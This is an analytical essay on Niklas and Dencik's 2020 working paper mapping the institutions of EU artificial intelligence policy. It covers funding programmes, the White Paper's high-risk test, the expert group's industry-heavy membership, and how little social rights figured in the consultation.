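# Niklas and Dencik's 2020 working paper on the institutions of European AI policy

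## The paper, its authors and EU policy on AI up to 2019

In July 2020 Jędrzej Niklas and Lina Dencik published *European Artificial Intelligence Policy: Mapping the Institutional Landscape*, a 34-page working paper from Cardiff University on the bodies making policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the European Union. They went through the official documents of EU institutions, committees and agencies, and set out what each body had said about AI and how the EU was funding it. They hoped this map would help people understand the "composition, accountability and power dynamics" of the EU debate, and offered it as a starting point for further research on AI and social justice.

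Niklas and Dencik follow the American legal scholar Ryan Calo in treating AI policy as a distinct area of policymaking that deals with the challenges AI raises, among them equity, safety, privacy, taxation and the loss of jobs. AI policy cuts across sectors (they call it "horizontal"), so no single ministry or committee is responsible for it.

Niklas is a lawyer with a doctorate from the University of Warsaw. Before his academic career he spent six years at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, where, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he worked on data protection, automated decision-making and the surveillance of vulnerable groups. He then held research posts at the London School of Economics and Cardiff University, and now teaches AI ethics at University of Cambridge Professional and Continuing Education. Dencik worked at Cardiff's School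 of Journalism, Media and Culture, which houses the Data Justice Lab, a research group, and has since moved to Goldsmiths, University of London. The working paper is part of the DATAJUSTICE project, which the European Research Council funded with a starting grant (no. 759903). The grant came from Horizon 2020, the EU research programme whose AI spending the paper describes.

Data justice is an approach that judges the collection and use of data by their effects on social justice, and not only on privacy or efficiency. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, trace much of its appeal to the debate after 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by intelligence agencies. People in that debate weighed security against privacy, as if surveillance affected everyone equally. Scholars of data justice object that organisations use data to sort populations, that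 the burden falls mostly on poor and marginalised people, and that it therefore matters who gets a say in how governments and companies use data. The idea is unsettled, as Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero admit, and its adherents disagree about what a claim of data justice is about, who may bring one and which institutions should decide it. Answering the question about institutions for Europe requires knowing which ones exist and what they do, so a map of them is useful.

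### How the EU makes policy

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and runs most of the funding programmes. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers sit, then amend the proposals and pass them together. Parliament can also adopt non-binding resolutions, which may push the Commission towards proposing a law. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, trade unions and other social organisations, and the European Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, give advice. About 40 agencies and independent bodies supply expertise or oversight.

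The Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, adopts legislation with Parliament. The European Council, where heads of state or government meet, sets the Union's general direction and passes no laws. In 1979, for example, the heads of government discussed a Commission paper on information technology at a summit in Dublin and gave their approval, but the ministers would have to pass any legislation. The British prime minister then told the House of Commons that the Commission would take any proposals to a council of ministers (Hansard, 1979). Niklas and Dencik confuse the two bodies once, when they say that Parliament adopts legislation with the European Council.

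Before proposing a law, the European Commission may publish a communication, which states its views and plans and has no legal force. Or it may publish a white paper, which sets out options, and invite public comment before deciding whether to propose a law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, began with a white paper. According to the Commission's chronology, the White Paper on AI came out in 2020, the proposal followed in April 2021, and Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal in December 2023. Niklas and Dencik were writing between the White Paper and the proposal, so nearly all the AI documents they collected are plans, opinions and guidelines that did not bind companies or governments.

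### AI in EU documents before 2018

Niklas and Dencik begin their history in the 1970s and 1980s, when papers of the European Communities, the EU's forerunner, occasionally mentioned AI. Most of these papers came from the Commission and its research programmes, and they described AI as a promising technology that deserved public money. Parliament also took an interest. In a November 1983 resolution on arms sales, it asked the Commission for a programme on computer-aided design, manufacturing systems and artificial intelligence.

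Niklas and Dencik find the worries of the time very similar to today's: competition from the United States and Japan, upheaval in the job market, strain on social policy, and harm to rights and freedoms. Their evidence includes the Commission paper that went to the Dublin summit. A contemporary account by a US State Department lawyer, *Europe Responds to the Challenge of the New Information Technologies* (Ramsey, 1981), supports their finding. Ramsey reports that Europe then supplied 16 per cent of the world computer market and the United States over 70 per cent. The Commission wanted Europe to have a third of the world market in computing and telecommunications by the end of the 1980s. It also knew that trade unions would not support a programme that put their members out of work, so it proposed retraining, talks between employers and unions at European level, and an assessment every five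 years of the new systems' effects on society.

The 1979 paper was about "telematics", though, which covered telecommunications, computers, microprocessors and data banks. It is good evidence that European anxiety about computing is old, but weaker evidence of an old debate about AI specifically.

AI research received European funding in the 1980s. The Commission set out its plans for ESPRIT, a joint research programme in information technology, in *Towards a European strategic programme for research and development in information technologies* (1982). The first phase ran from 1984 to 1988. According to CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, one of its five areas was the move from data processing to "knowledge processing", which the planners called the key to the next generation of computers. Foreign competition was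 again a motive. In a House of Commons debate, a speaker said Japan was reportedly putting about £200 million into its own "fifth generation" computer programme (Hansard, 1984). For the next phase, from 1987, CORDIS's *European strategic programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT)* lists "artificial intelligence and cognitive science" among the topics for basic research.

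The legal basis for such programmes was weak at first. During the Cold War, governments regarded science as a national matter and were suspicious of cooperation across borders, and for decades the Community had little direct say over research outside nuclear energy. The Single European Act of 1986, a revision of the treaties, gave it formal powers over research. Niklas and Dencik connect the Act with the Framework Programmes, the multi-year research budgets of which Horizon 2020 was the eighth. ESPRIT's dates suggest a small correction to this account, since the Community was already funding computer research two years before the Act, which therefore partly formalised existing work.

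Research policy had an economic purpose throughout. It was supposed to help build a single market and strengthen European industry, and in later years information technology received more of the money than energy or industry did. In the Lisbon Strategy of 2000, EU leaders promised "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world", with more and better jobs and greater social cohesion. Niklas and Dencik write that the strategy had a reputation as a failure, but its way of thinking about technology persisted.

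Even data protection law was partly motivated by the market. Several European countries passed data protection laws in the 1970s, but the laws differed. For example, some covered only automated files, while others covered paper files too. The European Parliament asked for a common directive in 1975 and again in 1979. According to Ramsey, Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted to protect citizens against abuse, but it held the free international flow of information to be of "almost equal importance" and feared that conflicting national laws would damage European integration. The Commission wanted a genuine common market in data processing. Niklas and Dencik conclude that such legislation was motivated more by building markets than by traditional human rights principles. On Ramsey's evidence, the two motives were closer to equal, at least in Parliament. The market motive matters for the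 later history because a law based on the single market has to satisfy people who care about trade as well as people who care about rights.

Niklas and Dencik searched EUR-Lex, the EU's online archive of legal and policy documents, and found that interest in AI rose sharply from 2017 after a slow start. More than 240 documents mentioned AI in 2018 and almost 170 in 2019.

These figures are only a rough guide. Each document counts once, whether it is entirely about AI or mentions it only in passing, and Niklas and Dencik's own list of the main European AI initiatives has just four entries for 2018. They do not give their search terms, so nobody can repeat the search exactly or tell whether it would have caught older terms such as "knowledge processing". They also do not compare the counts with the total number of documents in each year. The drop in 2019 may mean only that the institutions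 produced less of everything in an election year, with a new Parliament and a new Commission. The search is better evidence of the breadth of AI policy, since the documents dealt with security, transport, jobs, the space programme, language equality and climate change. This range fits the authors' view of AI policy as horizontal. A word search cannot show which of those documents mattered, or whose views prevailed in them.

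### The first documents about AI itself

AI became a policy area of its own under Jean-Claude Juncker, president of the Commission from 2014 to 2019. His large digital project was the Digital Single Market, a 2015 strategy to harmonise national rules in areas such as online trade, telecommunications and data, which led to more than 30 legislative proposals. Two laws the EU adopted in his term mattered especially for AI: the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which applied from May 2018, and a 2018 regulation on the free flow of non-personal data. Niklas and Dencik treat these laws as groundwork because developers need large amounts of good data, and the laws helped set the terms on which they could have it.

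In October 2017 the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the EU's member states, said that the EU needed a sense of urgency about trends such as AI. It invited the Commission to propose a European approach to AI.

On 10 April 2018, before the Commission had answered, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed to work together on technological and industrial capacity, on social and economic change such as the transformation of work, and on a legal and ethical framework. Their commitments were soft ones, to "exchange views", "encourage discussions" and "consider" giving AI priority in research funding. HIIG's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), a comment from a Berlin institute for internet research, called the declaration an informal agreement that hardly anyone had noticed, on a day when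 the press was busy with Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Senate. Romania, Greece, Cyprus and Croatia joined by July, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), so all the member states had then signed.

Judging by the list of signatures, governments had not yet decided which ministry should handle AI. Germany sent a state secretary for research, Malta its minister for education and employment, Sweden its minister for housing and digital development, Latvia an official from the ministry for the environment and regional development, and Norway an official from the transport ministry.

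Fifteen days later came the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the communication that the leaders had asked for. Its three goals match the three areas of the declaration:

- to boost technological and industrial capacity and get firms and public bodies to use AI, through investment in research and better access to data;
- to prepare for social and economic change, by modernising education and training, helping workers whose jobs would change and adapting social protection;
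- to ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework, with ethics guidelines and guidance on the existing rules about liability for defective products.

The Commission justified the investment by comparing Europe with its competitors, much as in 1979. It put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, against €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It wanted at least €20 billion in combined public and private investment by the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. Its own contribution up to 2020 was about €1.5 billion, so the target depended mostly on governments and companies it did not control. The Commission also wrote that AI had featured in its research programmes since 2004, with a focus on robotics. Unless it meant only robotics, this omits the earlier AI research funded under ESPRIT.

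The market argument for common rules also reappeared. Several countries were drafting national AI strategies, and Niklas and Dencik quote the Commission's call for legal solutions and technical standards that would "prevent a fragmentation of the single market" and so help AI start-ups. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* reported a fairly warm reception from the technology industry, the employers' federation BusinessEurope and the European trade union confederation. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the document offered each of them something and imposed no duties on them.

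In December 2018 the Commission followed up with its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which it had negotiated with the member states, Norway and Switzerland since June. The plan covered investment, data, skills and trust, and the parties were to review it every year. It encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy, or to include AI in a broader one, by mid-2019, but left the form and content to each government. When the plan came out, only France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom had a dedicated strategy.

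These negotiations took place in a group of national officials that had originally worked on digitising European industry. The Commission intended to develop a shared research agenda first through its existing partnerships with the robotics and big data industries, and later with other interested parties. It had assigned a High-Level Expert Group, whose members it chose, to draft ethics guidelines. The plan also included a commitment to review existing national and European law "where needed".

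## What the paper mapped in July 2020

Niklas and Dencik based their map on communications, opinions, resolutions, budget proposals, agency reports and many web pages that EU institutions had published by about June 2020. They interviewed nobody and did not code the texts against a fixed list of themes. This method suits an inventory, but it cannot show who persuaded whom while officials were drafting a document, and it relies largely on each institution's own account.

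Niklas and Dencik give the Commission the most space because it dominates the making of common policies. Throughout, they look for public research funding and rules for industry. They take this pair from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who describes them as the two ways liberal states intervene in technology.

### The White Paper and its test for high risk

Ursula von der Leyen, Juncker's successor as Commission president, had promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days, as Ulnicane recounts in *Artificial intelligence in the European Union* (2022). Within that time, on 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a set of options, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The same day it published a data strategy, which planned nine shared "data spaces" for fields such as health, energy and farming. Companies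 and public bodies could pool data in these spaces, partly to give European developers more material for training AI.

The White Paper has two halves. The "ecosystem of excellence" lists ways to get more AI made and used in Europe: testing centres, a leading research centre, master's programmes, help for small firms and a scheme to get public bodies to buy AI. The "ecosystem of trust" outlines possible new law. The Commission thought the halves supported each other, because people and companies would take up AI faster if they trusted it.

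Most of the new law would apply only to high-risk AI. To count as high-risk, an application generally had to meet two conditions at once:

- **a critical sector**: the law would contain a complete list of sectors where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector (the Commission suggested asylum, border control, the courts, social security and employment services);
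- **a critical use**: the particular use must itself be likely to create significant risks, such as injury, death, serious damage, or legal effects on a person's rights.

The Commission gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to schedule appointments. The system meets the sector condition because healthcare is on the list. But a scheduling error will not normally do enough harm to justify legislation, so the system does not meet the use condition and the new duties would not apply. If the same hospital used AI to look for tumours in scans, a mistake could kill a patient, and the system would presumably meet both conditions. Its makers and users would have duties concerning training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. For systems that do not meet both conditions, the Commission proposed a voluntary label, and existing law would still apply.

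As exceptions, AI for recruitment and remote biometric identification would always be high-risk, whatever the sector. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance in public places by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. The Commission did not decide whether to allow it, but promised a public debate about the circumstances, "if any", that might justify it.

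The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) thought the sector condition left a loophole. Its formal opinion, *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), gives the example of targeted advertising. Advertising is a low-risk sector, so a system that discriminates between customers or divides voters would fall outside the law however much harm it did. The EESC wanted the Commission to describe what makes an application dangerous and to regulate any application that fits, in any sector.

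The European Economic and Social Committee's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of political content on Facebook, where the use itself, collecting news items for readers, can pass as low-risk. This is a more serious problem for the Commission because dropping the list of sectors would not solve it. Harm to an election is spread over a whole society and may not show up as an injury to anyone in particular. The opinion's partial remedy is to count effects on society and the environment when judging a use.

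Niklas and Dencik, who had only a draft of this opinion, write that the committee criticised the risk-based approach. The committee adopted the opinion on 15 July 2020 by 207 votes to none, with six abstentions. In the adopted version, it welcomed the risk-based approach but objected to the sector condition.

The committee also wanted AI used to fire or evaluate workers to be classed as high-risk in every sector, and it wanted a ban on emotion detection in the workplace, because no sound evidence shows that software can read a person's feelings from their face, voice or heart rate. The Commission was closer to the committee on firing than it appears, because its exception covered recruitment "as well as situations impacting workers' rights", a phrase that surely includes dismissal. Niklas and Dencik omit this phrase, and the committee seems to have overlooked it too. The Commission and the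 committee did disagree about emotion detection, since the Commission was proposing conditions for risky AI, whereas the committee wanted to keep the option of refusing some kinds altogether.

The committee also complained that the White Paper had no strategy for AI's effects on jobs. Preparing for social and economic change had been one of the three goals of the 2018 strategy, but it had no obvious place in either of the White Paper's ecosystems. The Commission dealt with some of it in a communication on social policy that discussed platform workers and management by algorithm. The EESC had gone much further in an earlier opinion on AI and jobs, which Niklas and Dencik summarise at length. It argued that retraining was not enough and that Europe also had to discuss taxation, social protection and how to share the gains from digitalisation. It asked for a European transition fund, a role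 for workers in introducing AI, and limits on "digital Taylorism", in which software is used to control which tasks people do, when and how.

### The money

In the White Paper the Commission repeated its 2018 target of more than €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment. Niklas and Dencik describe the two programmes that were to supply most of the EU's own share in 2021–2027. Both were still proposals because the member states and Parliament had not agreed the budget.

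Digital Europe was a new programme for digital capacity, with a budget of €9.2 billion. Niklas and Dencik list €2.7 billion for supercomputing, €2.5 billion for AI, €1.3 billion for cybersecurity, €1.3 billion for digital technology in the public sector and €0.7 billion for skills, which add up to only €8.5 billion. The total is right, since it matches the European Commission's *EU budget* (2018), the press release that announced the programme. The error is in the cybersecurity figure and doesn't affect the one for AI. CEPIC's *EU budget* (2018), a notice from a picture-industry association, reproduces the Commission's breakdown with €2 billion for cybersecurity, which accounts for the missing €0.7 billion. Niklas and Dencik may have copied the €1.3 billion from the neighbouring line. Parliament and the Council later settled on a budget of about €7.6 billion, with €2.06 billion for AI, according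 to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation.

Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, was much larger, at €94.1 billion, but its budget did not show how much was meant for AI. AI research came mostly under a €15 billion heading called "Digital and industry", which also covered supercomputing, the future internet and low-carbon industry. Even if all €15 billion went to AI, the total with the AI part of Digital Europe would be €2.5 billion a year, an eighth of the target.

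Past spending is also hard to determine. The Commission counted €1.5 billion for AI research over three years, 70 per cent more than in the previous period. Niklas and Dencik found seven Horizon 2020 calls in 2018–2020 specifically about AI, the largest worth €48 million. The six for which they give budgets, including two on law enforcement, total about €154 million. Most of the €1.5 billion must therefore have gone through calls that covered AI among other subjects, or have come from other programmes.

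According to the working paper, nine Commission departments shared responsibility for Horizon 2020, and 22 bodies administered its budget. Niklas and Dencik also report complaints that poorer, mostly post-communist countries received less money than countries such as Germany and France. They cite Statewatch, a civil liberties group, which concluded that the security industry had shaped some of the research programmes.

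### Parliament, the liability experts and "electronic persons"

Parliament took up AI more than a year before the Commission had a strategy. In its resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, it asked for a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of advanced robots and codes of conduct for engineers. It also asked the Commission to explore whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause. More than 200 researchers, industry leaders and legal and ethics experts signed an open letter opposing this. According to Ulnicane, they thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and had taken its picture of them partly from science fiction; the resolution opens with a reference to Frankenstein's monster.

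The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies also rejected legal personality for AI. In its report of November 2019 it found that existing liability law gave victims "at least basic protection". The difficulty is in proving a claim. If a system is opaque and several companies have had a hand in it, a victim may be unable to show what went wrong or whose fault it was, and may get less compensation than if a human being had caused the same harm. The group therefore recommended several changes:

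- whoever operates a high-risk technology in public, such as a driverless car, should pay for the harm it does even if they were not at fault;
- producers should build in logs of how a system behaves, and should answer for defects that arise after sale if they still control the updates;
- the burden of proof should shift away from the victim where proving the case would be unreasonably hard or expensive;
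- insurance should be compulsory for some uses.

These proposals address the problem that the "electronic person" was meant to solve, without creating a new kind of defendant. Another objection to the idea, from the European Economic and Social Committee, was that people would have less reason to be careful if the machine were liable instead of them.

Parliament's later resolutions were more cautious. On 12 February 2019 it adopted a resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics, in which it preferred reviewing existing laws to passing new ones. Exactly a year later it adopted another on automated decisions and consumers. It wanted consumers to be told how a system works and how to reach a person with the power to change its decision. It also called for risk-based regulation, a week before the White Paper. By mid-2020 the legal affairs committee was working on four more reports, on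 ethics, liability, intellectual property and international law (including military uses).

### Regions, fundamental rights and data protection

The European Committee of the Regions mostly wanted a larger role for the authorities its 329 members represent. It said local authorities should help set the conditions for AI investment and the law should define their role, since they would hold a lot of data of interest to science and business. It also warned that EU research money could widen the gap between the cities and regions that win grants and those that do not. This was one of the few distributive arguments the paper mapped that did not concern workers. Some of the Committee's other ideas were promotional, such as offering remote islands as "living laboratories" for new technology.

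The Fundamental Rights Agency, which gives EU institutions expert advice on rights, published a paper on police use of facial recognition in 2019. It asked for a clear and detailed legal framework, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and supervision by an independent body. It was especially worried about live facial recognition and its use at demonstrations. Another of its papers covered the quality of the data behind AI systems. The agency had also begun a larger study of AI and fundamental rights, with results due later in 2020.

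The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how the EU institutions handle personal data and advises on new laws, was more willing to stop the use of a technology. In an article on facial recognition, the EDPS argued that precaution may justify a ban or a temporary freeze where the effects on society are uncertain. The EDPS also criticised business models that depend on "pervasive tracking" and warned that the planned data spaces should not strengthen the companies that already held most of the data. The working paper does not include the most relevant text, an EDPS opinion on the White Paper, which probably came out too late for a July publication. Wahl (2020), in *EDPS Opinion on AI White Paper*, dates it to 29 June 2020. The opinion discusses the risk-based approach, enforcement and remote biometric identification (EDPS, 2020).

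The paper's list of other agencies shows how far AI had spread into ordinary administration. One agency had studied AI in decisions on welfare benefits, another had studied its use in choosing which workplaces to inspect, and Europol was setting up an innovation laboratory.

### Two streams

Niklas and Dencik conclude that EU policy on AI mostly follows the traditional way of making technology policy. It has two streams. The EU funds innovation through grants, support for start-ups and research networks, and it regulates risk through data protection law, ethical codes and the approach in the White Paper.

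The two streams fairly describe what the Commission was chiefly doing in 2020, but they are not much of a discovery, because Niklas and Dencik started with Jasanoff's two categories and the Commission had divided its own White Paper in nearly the same way. Some of the material they mapped fits neither stream. The EESC's requests on taxation, social protection and sharing the gains from automation would neither fund innovation nor regulate a risky product, and neither would the second goal of the 2018 strategy, to prepare for social change.

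Krarup and Horst (2023), in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, offer a different account. They collected the 1,470 documents on EUR-Lex that mentioned AI, clustered the subject tags by computer, and closely read 27 documents, chosen partly using the working paper. They argue that the single market unifies EU AI policy. In the Commission's reasoning, data protection makes people trust digital services, trust leads them to use those services, and common rules let companies sell them in every member state. This makes ethics and markets parts of one argument. Their word counts are weak evidence, because "market" appears in many kinds of EU documents. The legal evidence is better because the Commission based its main digital proposals of 2020 and 2021, including the AI Act, on the treaty article about the internal market.

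Krarup and Horst deny that ethics and markets are opposites. Their argument is compatible with Niklas and Dencik's two streams, which separate funding from regulation, because the Commission can fund and regulate for the sake of the same market. But it does rule out reading the working paper as saying that funding is for the economy and regulation is for people's rights. The data spaces are hard to assign to either stream, since they needed both an investment of €4–6 billion and a new law on access to data.

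Ulnicane draws a different distinction, asking whether the EU acts as a "normative power", which spreads its values, or as a "market power", which relies on the size of its market. She counts both investment and regulation as market power, and finds the two kinds of power intertwined in the main documents from 2017 onwards. She agrees with Niklas and Dencik about the history, writing that fear of falling behind the United States and Asia has driven European research policy since the 1950s. The claim that the EU was following an older pattern is therefore better supported than the claim that the pattern has exactly two parts.

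### What is missing from the map

The most serious omission is the Council of the EU, which has no section. The paper's error about the European Council further obscures the Council of the EU's part in lawmaking. National ministers had a say over spending as well as rules, since programmes such as Digital Europe also needed their approval, as the Council's draft regulation shows. The working paper presents member states mainly as signatories of the 2018 declaration and partners in the Coordinated Plan, so readers cannot learn from it which governments wanted stricter rules and which wanted looser ones.

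Niklas and Dencik also leave out standards bodies, though they often mention standardisation. The Commission wrote in the White Paper that technical standards might fill in the detail of the new duties, which would give considerable influence to the organisations that write them.

Niklas and Dencik do not map lobbying, or civil society outside the official bodies. This is a large omission for a paper concerned with "power dynamics", although official documents would have contained little about either. Krarup and Horst cite a 2021 estimate by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 600 technology companies spent €97 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions.

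Niklas and Dencik's paper has a smaller gap on defence, as it does not discuss the future European Defence Fund. Ulnicane points out that the Commission excluded military AI from the White Paper without explaining why. A footnote in the same document nevertheless mentions AI projects under the fund.

Some of these limits come from the question Niklas and Dencik asked, as a comparison with an earlier survey shows. In March 2019 Charlotte Stix, then at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, published *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem*, a guide to the same institutions. She also used official documents and funding records, but she wanted to know what could make the EU a leader in AI. She therefore covered training, the loss of researchers to other countries, proposals for a European AI laboratory, and venture capital (€6.5 billion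 in the EU in 2016, against €39.4 billion in the United States). She gave no sections to Parliament's resolutions, the liability group, the Committee of the Regions, the Fundamental Rights Agency or the EDPS. Niklas and Dencik included all of these, and so recorded many more of the objections to the Commission's plans. But they missed one official adviser that Stix covered, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which had issued a statement on AI and robotics in 2018.

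## Who took part, and what the authors found in their later studies

In the working paper, Niklas and Dencik conclude that various "interests and concerns" were shaping European AI policy, but they do not judge whether the right people had a say in it. They mention civil society groups only briefly, as writers of ethical principles, members of an expert group and critics of particular programmes. In later studies, published in 2021 and 2024, they examined whose concerns counted, and Dencik wrote about the subject alone in 2025.

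### Who sat on the High-Level Expert Group

The working paper's only figures on participation concern the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG), which the Commission appointed in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and advise on policy and investment. The Commission chose the original 52 members from 500 applicants, according to AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making and had a seat in the group.

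By 2020 the group had 50 members, 29 of them organisations. Niklas and Dencik list 13 companies, five trade and business associations, four academic bodies or think tanks, three NGOs, two "other organizations", one professional association and one law firm. Companies and trade and business associations therefore made up 18 of the 29 organisations, or 62 per cent. The group's other 21 members sat as individuals, as representatives of a shared interest, or for public authorities.

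The figure for organisations overstates the business share of the whole group. Breton (2022), answering a European Parliament question for the Commission, gave the final membership as 23 experts from industry (46 per cent), 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities. If the Commission classified the organisations as Niklas and Dencik did, about five of the other 21 members came from industry and about 13 from academia. EUobserver's news article *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports 26 business representatives among 56 members, also 46 per cent. The higher total probably includes people who left and their replacements.

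The companies included Google, IBM, Bosch, BMW, Bayer and Santander, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. Civil society's few seats went to groups such as AlgorithmWatch, the digital rights organisation Access Now and BEUC, the umbrella body for consumer groups. The European Trade Union Confederation gained a seat only when one of its own unions withdrew to make room, EUobserver reports.

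EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members also belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded the Oxford laboratory of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both men denied that the money influenced their work. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, suggests that such funding can have an effect without anyone being dishonest, because academics who are critical of these companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies fund. Favourable views then become too common among the experts available to governments. Funding doesn't determine a member's position, though, since Access Now also took money from technology companies and pushed for regulation and for bans on some uses of AI.

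Breton defended the mix by saying that the group had to write investment recommendations as well as ethics guidelines, so it needed companies of different sizes and sectors. This is a fair reason to include many companies, but it does not explain why six people were enough for civil society. AI's effects on patients, jobseekers, migrants and benefit claimants differ at least as much as its effects on carmakers and banks. According to internal documents that EUobserver cites, the Commission first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission has since appointed a much larger body of 174 members to advise on the AI Act.

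### The ethics guidelines and their critics

The group published a draft of its guidelines in December 2018, which drew over 500 comments according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), and the final version in April 2019. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and wrote mostly about the second and third of these. The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these the group derived seven requirements:

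- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

A checklist turns the requirements into questions for the people who build or use a system. The questions on bias, for instance, cover the limits of the data and whether the data represent a diverse range of users. Organisations tried out the checklist until December 2019, and the group released a final version in July 2020, the same month as the working paper. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* describes the checklist as a tool for self-assessment.

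The group asked for special attention to children, people with disabilities and others at risk of exclusion, and to relationships of unequal power, such as that between employers and workers. But in a self-assessment, the developer or employer answers the questions and decides whether to consult workers.

Niklas and Dencik report that some people praised Europe for taking the lead on ethics, while others complained that nobody could enforce the guidelines. Some critics accused the Commission of "ethics-washing", or using talk of ethics to improve its image or delay regulation. One source for the charge is a newspaper article by Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who was in the group.

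Metzinger led the group's work on "red lines", uses of AI that the EU should prohibit. He told EUobserver that the chair, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed in. The final text listed "critical concerns" instead. This is one participant's account, but it describes a specific way the group's membership could have affected the result.

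Metzinger's account also bears on a criticism by Michael Veale, a scholar of technology law at University College London. As Niklas and Dencik summarise it, Veale thought the group exaggerated the role of technology, avoided the question of when not to use AI, and paid too little attention to infrastructure and power. They apply this criticism to the guidelines, but in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020) Veale was mainly assessing the group's other document, the 33 recommendations on policy and investment of June 2019. If Metzinger is right, the group did discuss when not to use AI, then dropped the subject under pressure.

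Some of those involved defended the group. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a member who ran the industry association DigitalEurope, called it "very diverse". Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, gave a more substantial defence in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She describes the guidelines as a "comprehensive framework" and, in her subtitle, as part of "a continuous journey" towards suitable governance. On this view, they should not be judged as a substitute for law.

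Later events partly support her. EUobserver reports that the Commission used five of the seven requirements in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so the guidelines did more than delay legislation. But the Commission left out environmental and social well-being, which it considered "too vague for a legal act". That requirement was the closest to the concerns about work and welfare that Niklas and Dencik studied next.

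### Social rights in the White Paper consultation

In *What rights matter?* (2021), Niklas and Dencik asked how much attention the European debate on AI gave to social rights, such as the rights to work, social security, health care and education. Social rights usually require the state to spend money and to restrict what employers and owners can do, so they affect how a society shares its wealth, whereas civil rights such as privacy mostly protect a person's freedom, often against the state. The White Paper says that AI can support social rights, but otherwise touches on them only in scattered references to health care, employment and public services.

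Niklas and Dencik took their material from the Commission's public consultation on the White Paper, which ran from February to June 2020 and received 1,215 submissions. People could fill in an online questionnaire, attach a document, or do both. They searched the questionnaire answers for keywords, then closely read the submissions of 74 organisations, along with four opinions from EU bodies.

| Type of contributor | Submissions | Analysed closely |
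|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 0 |
| Companies | 222 | 15 |
| Research organisations | 152 | 15 |
| NGOs | 138 | 12 |
| Business associations | 130 | 12 |
| Public authorities | 73 | 10 |
| Trade unions | 22 | 10 |
| Others | 72 | 0 |

Companies and business associations sent 352 submissions, or 44 per cent of those not from individual citizens. This is close to their share of the HLEG, although anyone could answer the consultation. The Commission's choice of experts is therefore unlikely to be the only reason business was so prominent. Companies also have more money and staff for this work than most NGOs, and more reason to follow a proposal that would regulate their products.

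In a keyword search of the questionnaire answers, "privacy" appeared 226 times and "discrimination" 196 times. But "labour rights" or "workers' rights" appeared only twice, "social rights", including variants such as "welfare rights", once, and "social security" or "social protection" once.

The design of the questionnaire makes the contrast less impressive. It had 16 closed questions and ten open ones. The ready-made answers included statements that AI may breach fundamental rights and that it may lead to discrimination, and one question concerned workers' rights, but nothing in the form mentioned social rights. Respondents were therefore partly repeating the Commission's vocabulary. Niklas and Dencik acknowledge that the form left little room for social rights and say this partly explains their absence.

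The search also compares unlike things, because "privacy" is one right and "social rights" is a whole category. "Healthcare" appeared 129 times and "education" 108 times, and both are subjects of social rights. Niklas and Dencik suggest that people may have had medical innovation and digital skills in mind. They may be right, but a word count can't show it. The count shows that people rarely used the language of social rights, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they cared about work, health or welfare.

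The close reading is better evidence, and it showed that more than 40 submissions discussed data protection and non-discrimination, while 15 referred explicitly to social rights. Several of the 15 treated social rights purely as a matter of discrimination. The European Disability Forum, for example, warned that an AI system for transport would probably ignore how people with disabilities travel.

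Trade unions had the most to say about work. The union federation industriAll wrote that AI allows employers to supervise all workers permanently, and that automated decisions on hiring and firing can leave a worker with no chance to argue their case. Other unions wanted workers to control the data AI generates about them, or wanted to negotiate with employers over the algorithms. A few submissions discussed financial support. IndustriAll asked for a European fund for workers and regions that lose out, much as the EESC had, and a Stanford University institute mentioned a universal basic income.

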